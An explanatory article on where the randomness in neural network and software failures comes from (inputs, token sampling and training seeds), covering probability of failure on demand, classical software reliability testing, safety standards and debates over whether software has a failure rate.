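# Sources of randomness in neural network failures: inputs, sampling and training runs

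## What it means for a failure to be random

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them step by step until the network's output on a large body of examples is close to what its developers want. The language models behind today's chatbots and software agents are neural networks with billions of weights. They do most of their tasks correctly, but usually nobody can tell in advance which ones they will fail. People therefore call the failures random and give them probabilities, such as one failure in a hundred tasks or one in ten thousand.

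A failure can be random because of the inputs, the sampling or the training run. Nobody knows which task will arrive next. Many models also choose their output partly at random, so the same model can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. Training involves chance too, so the same developers with the same data could have ended up with a different model that fails on different tasks. Engineers who studied ordinary software based their theory of reliability on unpredictable inputs. People who test language models mostly measure the variation from sampling, while a separate line of research trains the same network many times and compares the results. All three groups use the phrase "probability of failure", but they do not always mean the same probability.

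### A refund agent

An online shop might handle refund requests with an agent, a language model with access to the shop's systems. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and either issues the refund or passes the case to a person. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes Amazon's version, which verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item arrived, generates a return address and issues the refund. It brings in a human when the amount exceeds the company's pre-approved limit or the case needs human judgment.

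An agent can fail in many ways. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a set of test tasks for workplace agents, includes six from the support desk of an e-commerce company. In one, a customer demands a refund far above the limit, and the agent fails if it promises the money. In another, two customer accounts look alike, and the agent has to act on the right one.

Suppose the shop's agent unexpectedly pays a refund that it should have refused. The cause may have been an unusual request. Somebody asked to return a gift that another person had bought, and the agent sent the money to the wrong person. It would do the same every time it received that message. The shop could not predict the failure because it did not know that such a message would arrive.

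The agent may instead have failed on a routine request through bad luck. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and software called the sampler draws one token according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread across the tokens. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. At a temperature of one, the sampler uses the model's own probabilities, according to *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026). As the temperature falls towards zero, the most likely token takes nearly all the probability, and at zero the sampler always picks it.

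Suppose the agent has written "Your refund is" and only two next tokens matter. The right one is "under", as in "under review", and the wrong one is "approved". If the right token scores four points higher, the wrong token has a probability of 1.8 percent at a temperature of 1, and 0.03 percent, or about one in 3,000, at a temperature of 0.5.

A single token can decide a whole case, because the model computes each later token from text that includes it. For example, a refund agent that has written "approved" will probably go on to issue the payment. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at 500 programming tasks, with ten attempts per task in each configuration. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to use different strategies.

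The remaining explanation is that, before the shop ever used the agent, the training run happened to produce a model that mishandles gift returns. A training run is one execution of the training procedure, and it yields one set of weights. A number called the training seed determines the run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Another seed would have produced different weights, and perhaps a model that handles gift returns properly. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, lists training seeds among the things that can make a model's test results vary, but notes that people do not typically count training as noise.

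A single incident can involve all three sources of randomness. The gift return was a rare input, the model trained with this seed gave the wrong token a probability of 30 percent where a model trained with another seed would have given it one percent, and sampling picked that token.

### Faults, failures and demands

Reliability engineers distinguish defects from failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault is active when it causes an error and dormant otherwise. This definition allows for faults outside the system, but in the narrower sense that suits software, a fault is a defect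 in the system itself.

The blind spot for gift returns is a fault in this sense. It is in the weights from the end of training and stays dormant through weeks of ordinary requests, and the payment to the wrong person is the failure. The unlucky token is harder to classify. Presumably the fault is the 1.8 percent probability that the weights give to "approved" at a point where it should be near zero. That fault is present in every run, and the draw determines whether a failure follows. Somebody can often find the faulty line in an ordinary program, but usually nobody can identify the faulty weights in a neural network, so the cause tends to remain a hypothesis.

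A demand is one occasion when the system has to do its job, which for the agent is one refund request. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs the system receives in use. The usual measure for systems that act when called upon is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the chance that a demand drawn from the operational profile ends in failure. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, cites the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which had to meet a pfd of one in a thousand.

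A system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) depends on the environment it is used in. Littlewood points out that people who speak loosely of a software product's reliability mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. An agent that mishandles gift returns will have a higher pfd in January than in June, even with the same weights, because more of its requests in January are gift returns.

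### Three averages

A little notation keeps the sources of chance apart. Let x be the input, s the training seed and r the run, meaning one execution of the finished model on one input. Then

Z(x, r, s) = 1 if the model from seed s fails on input x in run r, and 0 otherwise.

The letter r stands for whatever can differ between two runs of the same model on the same input, mainly the sampler's draws. Researchers can vary r and s separately. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) reports results for every combination of two training seeds and five sampling seeds, using small models that write graphs as text. Changing the training seed moved the average scores by less than the typical spread among sampling seeds, though two training seeds are a very small sample.

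The line between x and r is partly a matter of choice. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents by having a second language model play the customer. The customer's situation and the shop's database stay the same across repeats, but the customer's wording varies, as does the agent's. The customer's wording belongs to r if x means the customer's problem, but it belongs to x if x means the exact text that the agent receives. Under the second definition, some of what looked like luck in the run is a difference between inputs.

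One observation of Z is a bare zero or one. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes the trouble this causes for 33 models that rejected or ignored the instruction to decode at temperature zero. With one attempt per input length, the test could not distinguish a model that was reliably wrong at that length from one that was occasionally wrong. It takes repeated runs to tell, and their average is the per-input failure probability:

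q_s(x) = the average of Z(x, r, s) over runs r.

When discussing only one model, we drop the seed and write the corresponding success probability as p(x) = 1 − q(x). Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat this probability as a fixed, generally unknown number for a given task and agent, so the outcome can differ between repeated attempts while the probability stays the same.

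Averaging over inputs as well gives the failure probability of the deployed model, its pfd:

P_s = the average of q_s(x) over the operational profile.

Milletarì and Kundu give an example with two tasks. The first makes up three quarters of the demands, and the agent succeeds on it 20 percent of the time. The second makes up the remaining quarter, and the agent succeeds on it 80 percent of the time. The overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, so the overall failure probability, P_s, is 0.65, although the agent fails 80 percent of the time on the first task and 20 percent on the second.

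The last average runs over training seeds. It gives the failure probability of the training recipe, that is, of the data, the network design and the procedure taken together, before anyone knows which model will come out:

P = the average of P_s over seeds s.

The refund agent shows how much these can differ. Suppose four seeds in five produce a sound model and the fifth produces one with the blind spot. The figures in the table are invented.

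| Kind of request | Share of requests | q_s(x), sound model | q_s(x), model with blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Above the refund limit | 9% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gift return | 1% | 0.05 | 1 |
| All requests (P_s) | 100% | 0.0032 | 0.0127 |

The recipe's failure probability P is 0.8 × 0.0032 + 0.2 × 0.0127, or about 0.0051.

A customer with a gift to return cares about q_s(x) for that request. With the blind-spot model it is 1, so her request always fails, even though the agent gets almost 99 percent of all requests right. The shop uses one model for the whole stream of requests, so it needs P_s, which is about 32 failures in 10,000 requests for a sound model and 127 for a blind-spot model. A developer who has to choose between two recipes, or who plans to retrain next month, needs P. Here P is 0.0051, but no shop experiences that rate, because it lies between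 the rates of the two kinds of model. The shop also can't assume that its measured P_s will hold for next month's model, since retraining draws a new seed.

### Chance and ignorance

People use probability for two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty (*alea* is Latin for a die) is uncertainty that people treat as chance, which more knowledge of the system would not remove. Before a die is thrown, the chance of a six is one in six, and for practical purposes studying the die further will not improve on that estimate. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance of something already fixed, and evidence can reduce it. If the die has already landed under a cup, an onlooker will still say one in six, but lifting the cup would show the result. The statistician David Spiegelhalter makes the same point with a coin in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*. He asks people for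 the probability of heads before he flips it, and again after he has flipped it, looked and covered it up. Most people hesitate the second time and then give the same answer.

The difference affects what the shop can learn by testing. The shop starts with a 20 percent probability that it has the blind-spot model. The weights already exist, so which model it has is already fixed. A few trial gift returns will reveal which one it is, because the blind-spot model fails every one, while the sound model fails one in twenty. Requests above the limit fail 2 percent of the time. Testing can measure that rate more precisely, but it won't tell the shop whether the next such request will fail.

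In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it, and aleatory otherwise. People can reasonably disagree about which label fits the training seed.

### Four views of where the chance lies

Classical software reliability theory attributes the randomness of failures to the inputs. Littlewood writes that if a program has failed once on an input, it will always fail on that input until somebody removes the fault. It is uncertain only when such an input will next occur. In the notation above, q_s(x) is either 0 or 1, and P_s is the share of demands that fall on inputs that cause failures. In an example from Wang, a model answers true-or-false questions deterministically and is right on half of all the questions that an examiner might set. Its score on 100 questions drawn from that population still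 has a standard deviation of five.

Others conclude from the same determinism that software has no meaningful failure rate. They argue that hardware breaks at random as it wears out, whereas a program does not wear out and its failures are "systematic", meaning that they follow from mistakes in its design. On this view, trust in a program has to be justified by something other than a probability, such as the care that went into building it. Littlewood calls the contrast between random and systematic failures very misleading, because "systematic" describes how a fault produces a failure, not when the failure will occur.

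Researchers who evaluate language models by repeated attempts treat sampling as the source of randomness. They run the same model on the same task many times and find that q_s(x) often lies strictly between 0 and 1, so they measure how often at least one of several attempts succeeds, or how often all of them do.

Researchers who compare training runs locate the randomness earlier, in training. They treat the deployed model as one random draw from the many models that the same training recipe could have produced, and ask how much P_s, or the set of inputs on which the model fails, would change with another seed.

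## The view that chance lies in the inputs

In classical software reliability theory, a program always responds to a given input in the same way, and only the arrival of inputs is random. Littlewood concludes that the same probabilistic measures are appropriate for failures caused by design mistakes and by worn-out components, although engineers usually estimate those measures with different models for the two kinds of failure.

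Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, traces the uncertainty to not knowing which inputs would make the program fail and not knowing which inputs it will receive. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, classes the first kind of uncertainty as epistemic and the second as aleatory. A complete list of the messages that a refund agent mishandles would remove the epistemic uncertainty, but the shop still couldn't tell whether one of those messages would arrive on a given day.

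Even engineers who doubt that testing can establish very high reliability accept that chance lies in the inputs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli grant that a program does not wear out and is simply correct or incorrect, so its reliability means little in isolation. But its environment gives it an unpredictable series of inputs, so it produces errors at unpredictable times. Engineers who deny that software has a failure rate accept only the first part of this argument, that a program is simply correct or incorrect.

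*Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* illustrates this view with balls in an urn. Each time a program runs, somebody takes a white ball if the output was right or a black one if it was wrong, writes the input on it and puts it in the urn. The colour depends only on the input and never changes. After long use, the urn holds the program's operational history, with common inputs on many balls and rare inputs on few. Drawing a ball, noting its colour and putting it back is then a game of chance, even though the program involves no chance.

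### The profile's weight on the failing inputs

The probability of drawing a black ball is the pfd. If w(x) is the probability that the operational profile gives to input x, then

pfd = the sum of w(x) q(x) over all inputs x,

which is the total weight that the profile puts on the failing inputs, since q(x) is either 0 or 1 for a deterministic program.

The formula does not include the number of failing inputs, so a program may fail on a million inputs that almost never occur and still be very reliable. The formula also gives the size of the seasonal effect of gift returns. If a refund program fails on every gift return and on nothing else, and gift returns rise from 1 to 6 percent of requests, the pfd rises from 0.01 to 0.06 even though the code is unchanged. Zhao credits the engineer John Musa, who wrote on operational profiles in 1993, with explaining how these profiles connect testing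 to the frequency of demands in actual use.

A reliability figure therefore holds only for the profile it was estimated from. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the future profile must be identical to the past one. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it no longer does its normal job. The developer's records of normal operation leave this mode out. A new customer's inputs might match those records except that the combination occasionally occurs by accident. If it occurs once in 500 demands, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at least one in 500, however many failure-free years the records contain.

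### How many demands without a failure are enough

Assessors usually want to show that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below some limit. The simplest way is to run the program on demands drawn from the operational profile and observe no failures. The calculation that supports the limit treats the demands as a Bernoulli process, a series of trials in which the probability of failure stays constant and no trial affects another.

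If the pfd is p, one demand succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n demands in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The assessor picks n so large that a program with a pfd of p would pass the whole test only with a small probability α:

(1 − p)^n = α, so n = ln α / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln α / p.

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. For 95 percent confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln 0.05 is about 3, so the test needs about 3/p failure-free demands. For 99 percent confidence, it needs about 4.6/p. A limit of one in a thousand therefore requires about 3,000 or 4,600 demands, and a limit ten times lower requires ten times as many. A Bayesian assessor who starts by treating all values of p as equally likely gets nearly the same numbers, because the exponent changes only from n to n + 1.

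For a system that runs continuously, the assessor measures the failure rate per hour instead of per demand. If the assessor starts with all failure rates equally plausible, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing will survive another t hours with probability t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a year without failure justifies only an even bet on a second year without failure, as Littlewood also reports.

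A failure during the test ends the count of failure-free demands. Fixing the fault does not restore the count because, as Littlewood points out, a fix can introduce a new fault of any size. The conservative approach is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the demands since the last repair.

The assumptions are also stricter than they look. Ladkin and Littlewood require the program to start each demand from the same state and the testers to notice every failure. Many protection systems meet the first condition because they reset after each use. Linux does not, because it leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to supply its random-number generator. Software may also depend on something its developer does not know about. In one assessment, the developer was sure that the software did not depend on satellite positioning signals, but it soon stopped working properly after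 the assessors switched on a jammer.

### A reactor and an aircraft

The protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station runs to about 100,000 lines, with a much simpler hard-wired system as a backup. According to Littlewood's 1996 essay, the software's probability of failure on demand originally had to be below one in 10,000. People doubted that anyone could demonstrate that level, and a new analysis of the whole reactor's safety found that one in 1,000 would be enough.

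The engineers had tested the software intensively before licensing, but not with a statistically representative sample of operational demands, so they could not use the formula above. Experts weighed the tests together with an analysis of the code and the quality of the development process, and agreed that the evidence supported a failure probability of one in 1,000 but not one in 10,000. Statistical testing came after licensing. Littlewood reports that it used roughly 46,000 demands, which would support one in 10,000 at 99 percent confidence if none failed. Such a test is feasible because a protection system is idle most of the time, and testers can skip the idle periods.

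Testing is much harder for flight control. Software that keeps a civil aircraft in the air must usually have fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. By the formula, showing this with 95 percent confidence takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements like this prompted their work on the limits of testing.

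Butler and Finelli consider a somewhat stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Observing one failure would take that long on average with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and they note that budgets rarely allow more than ten. Running the tests faster helps only if inputs are rare in normal use. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month could be tested to this target in 16 days. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs every second, so skipping the wait between inputs would save no time.

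This is a limit on what anyone can show before a system enters service. Littlewood accepts that some aircraft have turned out to be extremely reliable, but people learned that only from years of flying them.

### Large faults and small ones

Developers seem unlikely to reach the target by debugging in a practical amount of time, because improvement slows as testing continues. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which a program still failed on about eight inputs in 10,000 after six bugs had been removed. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood's figures for a command-and-control system show the same slowdown. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than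 fourfold.

Faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures, and those that cause failures frequently tend to appear first. Littlewood reproduces data that E. N. Adams published in 1984 on faults in nine large IBM software products. Adams sorted the faults into eight classes by the average time a fault takes to cause a failure. In every product, roughly a third of the faults were in the rarest class, where a fault causes a failure about once in 5,000 years.

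The table gives Adams's figures for one of the products. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that the rates of separate faults can be added together.

| Average time for one fault to show itself | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
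| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 19 months | 0.7% | 42.5% |

Fewer than 1 percent of the faults cause over 40 percent of the failures, and the largest class of faults causes almost none. Zhao illustrates this with round numbers. Removing a hundred faults that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years on average prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

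A count of bugs is therefore a poor guide to reliability, and so is a test designed to find bugs. Zhao separates debug testing, which deliberately favours hard or suspicious cases, from acceptance testing, which imitates real use. Language model benchmarks mostly resemble debug testing, because their tasks are difficult and carefully chosen. An assessor can still estimate reliability from hard cases by weighting each one according to the operational profile, but only if the tests cover every kind of demand in the profile.

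### Image classifiers, cell by cell

The definition of the pfd applies directly to a neural network. A trained image classifier at fixed settings gives the same image the same label every time, so its label for each image is either right or wrong. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use the probability of misclassification per input, which is the total probability that the profile assigns to the images the network misclassifies. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines the failure probability of a learned model in the same way.

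Estimating it is difficult because a classifier can change its answer when a few pixels change slightly. A test on one image tells the assessor little about the images right next to it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore divided the space of inputs into small cells and estimated the error in each. Their main example was a network that sorts points in a square into two classes. They took these steps:

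1. They measured the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, which was 0.004013, and made the cells 0.004 wide. Each cell should then contain points of only one true class. This gave 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells.
2. They estimated the profile's weight on each cell from the density of the data points around it.
3. They gave each cell a correct label, taken from the data points inside it. For an empty cell they used the network's own majority answer on random points. A cell with conflicting labels counted as a complete failure.
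4. They drew random points in each cell and recorded the share that the network got wrong.
5. They multiplied each cell's error by its weight and added up the results.

The plain average of the cell errors was 0.30 percent, and the weighted sum was 0.49 percent. The weighting raised the figure because the network made most of its mistakes near the border between the classes, where inputs were also most common. A cell's error, which can be any fraction between 0 and 1, is the share of neighbouring inputs that the network gets wrong, and does not imply that its output for any one of them varies.

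The network's error on ordinary test data was 1.8 percent, well above the cell estimate. If the test points came from the operational profile, as the method assumes, the two figures estimate the same probability and should roughly agree. Some of the gap may come from the empty cells, where the network's own outputs determine which answers count as correct, so its errors can be missed.

The larger problem is the number of cells. With 250 divisions along each dimension, two dimensions give 62,500 cells and eight give about 10¹⁹, and even a small image has hundreds of pixels. Zhao, Huang and colleagues compressed two standard sets of small images to eight and 16 dimensions and examined only the cells with the most weight. For photographs of everyday objects, they obtained an error of 23 percent, compared with 8.5 percent on the test data. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine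 Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended the method to simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

Later work on vehicles focuses more on weak evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) treats each decision of a classifier as one demand and adds the probability of a false alarm to that of a miss. Its method searches all the sets of prior beliefs that fit what the assessor is prepared to assert, and reports the one that gives the least support to the claim of reliability. The calculation assumes that successive decisions are independent, which is at best approximately true when a car drives for miles in the same weather.

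### What is harder for language models

Engineers can say what range a protection system's few sensor readings will fall in. But a language model accepts any text, so nobody can list its possible inputs or give each one a probability. Researchers therefore group the inputs into kinds of task.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They measure success on each kind of task and then weight the results by an operational profile. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o answered 90.9 percent of questions correctly in one set of reading tasks and 55.2 percent in another. If the harder set makes up 10 percent of the demands, these figures imply a pfd of about 0.13. If it makes up 90 percent, the pfd is about 0.41, and the chance of ten correct answers in a row falls from about 26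 percent to about 0.5 percent, although the model is the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90 and 84 percent on the two sets, so the mix has little effect on its pfd. The weights in these experiments were assumed or taken from dataset sizes, not measured in use.

A company can estimate the weights from its records, and *More Agents, More Reliable* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that doesn't require a firm prior belief about usage. If m of M recorded demands are of a given kind, the expected share of that kind lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the strength of the prior, measured in demands. With s = 2, five gift returns among 100 requests give a range of 4.9 to 6.9 percent, while 500 among 10,000 give a range of 5.00 to 5.02 percent. The formula assumes that next month's requests will resemble the recorded ones.

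Tunctürk and colleagues also faced the question of what counts as a new demand. They tested agents that read official hazard statements for chemicals, submitting nine substances ten times each. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 attempts. Its estimated probability of failure on demand (pfd) ranged from 0.05 to 3.6 percent, depending on the prior, when every attempt counted as a separate demand. But ten successes on acetone are little evidence of how the agent will do on another chemical, and counting each substance once raised the upper estimate to 34 percent.

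Sorting requests by task also leaves out their wording. Two customers can ask for the same thing in different words and get different results. Zhao cites an experiment in which changes of format that left the meaning intact moved the accuracy of one older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by as much as 76 percentage points. He therefore splits the profile into the probability w(d) of each task d and the probability K(x | d) that a customer expresses the task as text x:

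pfd = the sum over tasks d of w(d) × the sum over texts x of K(x | d) q(x).

The experiment shows how much wording can matter, but not how often customers use the formats that cause problems. The assessor needs evidence about K to find that out, and artificial paraphrases do not provide it.

The sampler, by contrast, changes the theory little. If q(x) lies between 0 and 1, the same sum gives the pfd. Each demand still fails independently with the same probability, as long as it starts in a fresh session and is drawn independently from a stable profile, so the formulas 3/p and 4.6/p still hold. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* suggests handling chance inside a program by following every possible result of each random step, but warns that the number of paths grows very quickly. A language model takes a random step at every token, but an assessor who only counts failures does not need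 to trace the paths.

Independence and a stable profile are harder to ensure. In a long conversation, an early mistake becomes part of the input to every later answer. Requests from different customers can share an outdated policy document or a faulty connection. Users change what they ask for as they learn what the system can do, and the provider may change the model, its instructions or its filters. Zhao argues that any such change may require a new assessment.

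His example is an assistant that answers billing disputes. The company will accept it only if, with 95 percent confidence, fewer than 2.5 percent of conversations contain a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice or the disclosure of private account details. In his invented data, the estimate is 1.8 percent but the upper confidence limit is 2.9 percent, so the assistant does not pass. By the formula for failure-free testing, 119 conversations without a serious failure would be enough. Collecting that many is easy, but it is hard to show that they represent next month's customers and that the judge noticed every serious failure.

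Some users also choose inputs to make the system fail. Zhao notes that attackers can adapt to a system's defences, so the risk they pose need not follow the operational profile. If someone discovers that a refund agent pays the wrong person whenever a gift is returned, gift returns may no longer be 1 percent of requests, and the shop cannot learn the new share from its earlier records.

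## The view that software failures have no meaningful rate

Many safety engineers accept a probability of failure for a valve or a circuit board, because metal corrodes and manufactured parts vary, but refuse to give one to software. They would rather prevent mistakes in a program than estimate how often those mistakes will cause failures. The main safety standards for cars and aircraft take a similar approach.

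### Random and systematic failures

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars, separates random hardware failures from systematic ones. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other organisations, quotes the standard's definitions. A random hardware failure "can occur unpredictably during the lifetime of a hardware element" and follows a probability distribution. A systematic failure follows deterministically from some cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation can eliminate it. For example, a sensor burning out in one car is a random failure, but if the designers chose a sensor that cannot stand the heat of the engine, the failure is systematic because it threatens every car of that model.

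Hardware can fail randomly or systematically, but for software the standard considers only systematic failures. Carmakers therefore calculate failure probabilities for hardware and rely on disciplined development for software, with traceable requirements, several levels of testing and strict version control. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, describe the underlying assumption that enough rigour reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level, so nobody has to estimate it.

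Civil aviation makes a similar division. Regulators limit how often a harmful event may happen, from once in a thousand flight hours for a minor event to once in a billion for a catastrophe. Engineers divide each limit among the hardware components using a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause the event. Software instead gets a development assurance level, from E up to A, and higher levels require stricter development and checking. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* explains that the recommended fault trees leave out errors in conventional software, so the calculation in effect treats their probability as zero.

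DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, warns that an assurance level does not imply a failure rate. The reason it gives is that the methods available at the time for predicting software reliability did not produce results that deserved confidence. This is a practical objection, and a weaker claim than saying that software has no failure rate.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, includes a statistical method for assessing software. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of permitted failure probabilities. Annex D of its seventh part lists how much failure-free operation existing software needs to qualify for each level at 95 percent confidence.

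| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

The figures follow the 3/p rule for failure-free testing, with p at the strict end of each range. The annex is advisory, and the record must come from exactly the same software. Kaindl and Kramer give the example of a program built for SIL 1 that later qualifies for SIL 2 through long successful use. Even supporters of the method dislike the text. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, concluded that Annex D is not a helpful guide, and he and Littlewood tried to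 clarify it.

### The case against a failure rate

Their attempt set off an argument on a mailing list for safety engineers. Littlewood repeated his view that software failures can be systematic and still occur at random. Tudor (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, argued that this is a contradiction, because software either works in its context of use or it doesn't, and a messy world does not make its execution random. He wanted the whole subject removed from the standard, and complained that this kind of thinking cost industry and taxpayers money and held back the British nuclear sector.

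This argument from determinism is weak. Tudor is right that the execution involves no chance, but a probability of failure on demand (pfd) depends on which demand comes next as well as on the code. A shop whose refund program fails on every gift return can budget for those failures without believing that the program behaves randomly.

Daniels and Tudor made better arguments in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, published in January 2022 in the first issue of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's journal. They accept that each execution either succeeds or fails, but deny the usual formulas' assumption that the probability of success is the same every time.

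One reason is that programs can keep data from one execution to the next. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. When the counter passes its maximum of 65,535, it returns to zero and the program produces a wrong output. After 65,535 successes, the 3/p rule would support a pfd below about one in 22,000, yet the next execution is certain to fail. The tests were not independent, because each one moved the program closer to the failure. Jensen (2015), who had worked on military systems, had raised a related objection on the mailing list, arguing that software failures in combat are so irregular and interdependent that classical probability describes them badly.

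Another reason is that nobody fully knows the operational profile. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without failing, and then fail on 29 February 2020. Daniels and Tudor also cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where a change in operating conditions from Ariane 4 had catastrophic effects on the software's behaviour. Somebody may even have deliberately hidden a trigger in the code, and the program can work normally for years until the trigger occurs.

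Finally, developers must start collecting evidence again with each new version unless they can justify keeping the old evidence. Suppose a program handles 1,000 demands a month and gets a new release every month. Each release can then have at most 1,000 failure-free demands, which is only enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below about 0.3 percent, however many years the product has been on sale.

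Daniels and Tudor would rely on rigorous development and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a program meets its requirements. They point out that about 27,000 commercial jets are in service and that, in nearly 30 years, nobody has attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software developed to the DO-178 standard failing to implement its requirements. When software did contribute to accidents, the requirements were often unsafe. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, as its requirements specified.

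Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *Letter to the Editor*, reply that the appeal to 30 years of service is a loose statistical argument. To make it properly, Daniels and Tudor would first have to show that most of these systems reached the required failure rate and that following DO-178 was the reason. They could then estimate how likely the same methods are to succeed on the next aircraft. The objection is fair, because a good record on past projects can support confidence in a new program only if the projects are comparable, which is also an assumption about a profile and a process.

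### Deterministic and unpredictable

In *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) answer the argument from determinism. A process is deterministic if its starting state and inputs fix everything that follows. It is predictable only if somebody can work out the result in time to use it, and a program can be deterministic without being predictable.

Their simplest example is a pseudo-random number generator, a program that produces numbers that look random. It always produces the same output from the same starting value, which lets developers test it. Anyone could in principle trace its steps by hand, but the only feasible way to predict the output of a well-designed generator is to run it.

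Their other example is a short program that starts with x = 0.534 and repeatedly replaces x with λ(1 − x²) − 1. After a very large number of steps, it outputs 1 if x is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For some values of λ the calculation is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow until they dominate the result. When λ = 2, the rule becomes 1 − 2x². If x is the cosine of an angle θ, the new value is −cos 2θ, so every step doubles any error in the angle. An error of one part in a million grows to the size of the angle after about 20 steps. Computers round their numbers, so after enough steps the computed answer may not match the mathematically correct one.

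Probability is still useful here, even though the program is deterministic. For almost any starting value, about two thirds of the numbers in the series are below 0.5, so someone who cannot trace the calculation can reasonably offer odds of two to one that the output will be 1.

Ladkin and colleagues also compare software to a thrown die. If a robot hand throws the die in a closed room, physics determines which face lands on top, and an onlooker who films the release could in principle calculate the result. The throw is a game of chance for people who know only roughly how the hand moves. An engineer who rejects probability for software because code is deterministic would have to reject it for dice too.

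### What the replies leave standing

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, argues that the counter and leap-year examples break the rules of the method. If the program starts every trial from the same state, as the method requires, the counter never reaches its limit. In the leap-year example, the date is an input and the test included no future dates, so no statistician should have felt confident about them. Littlewood and Strigini call the leap-year case a textbook mistake.

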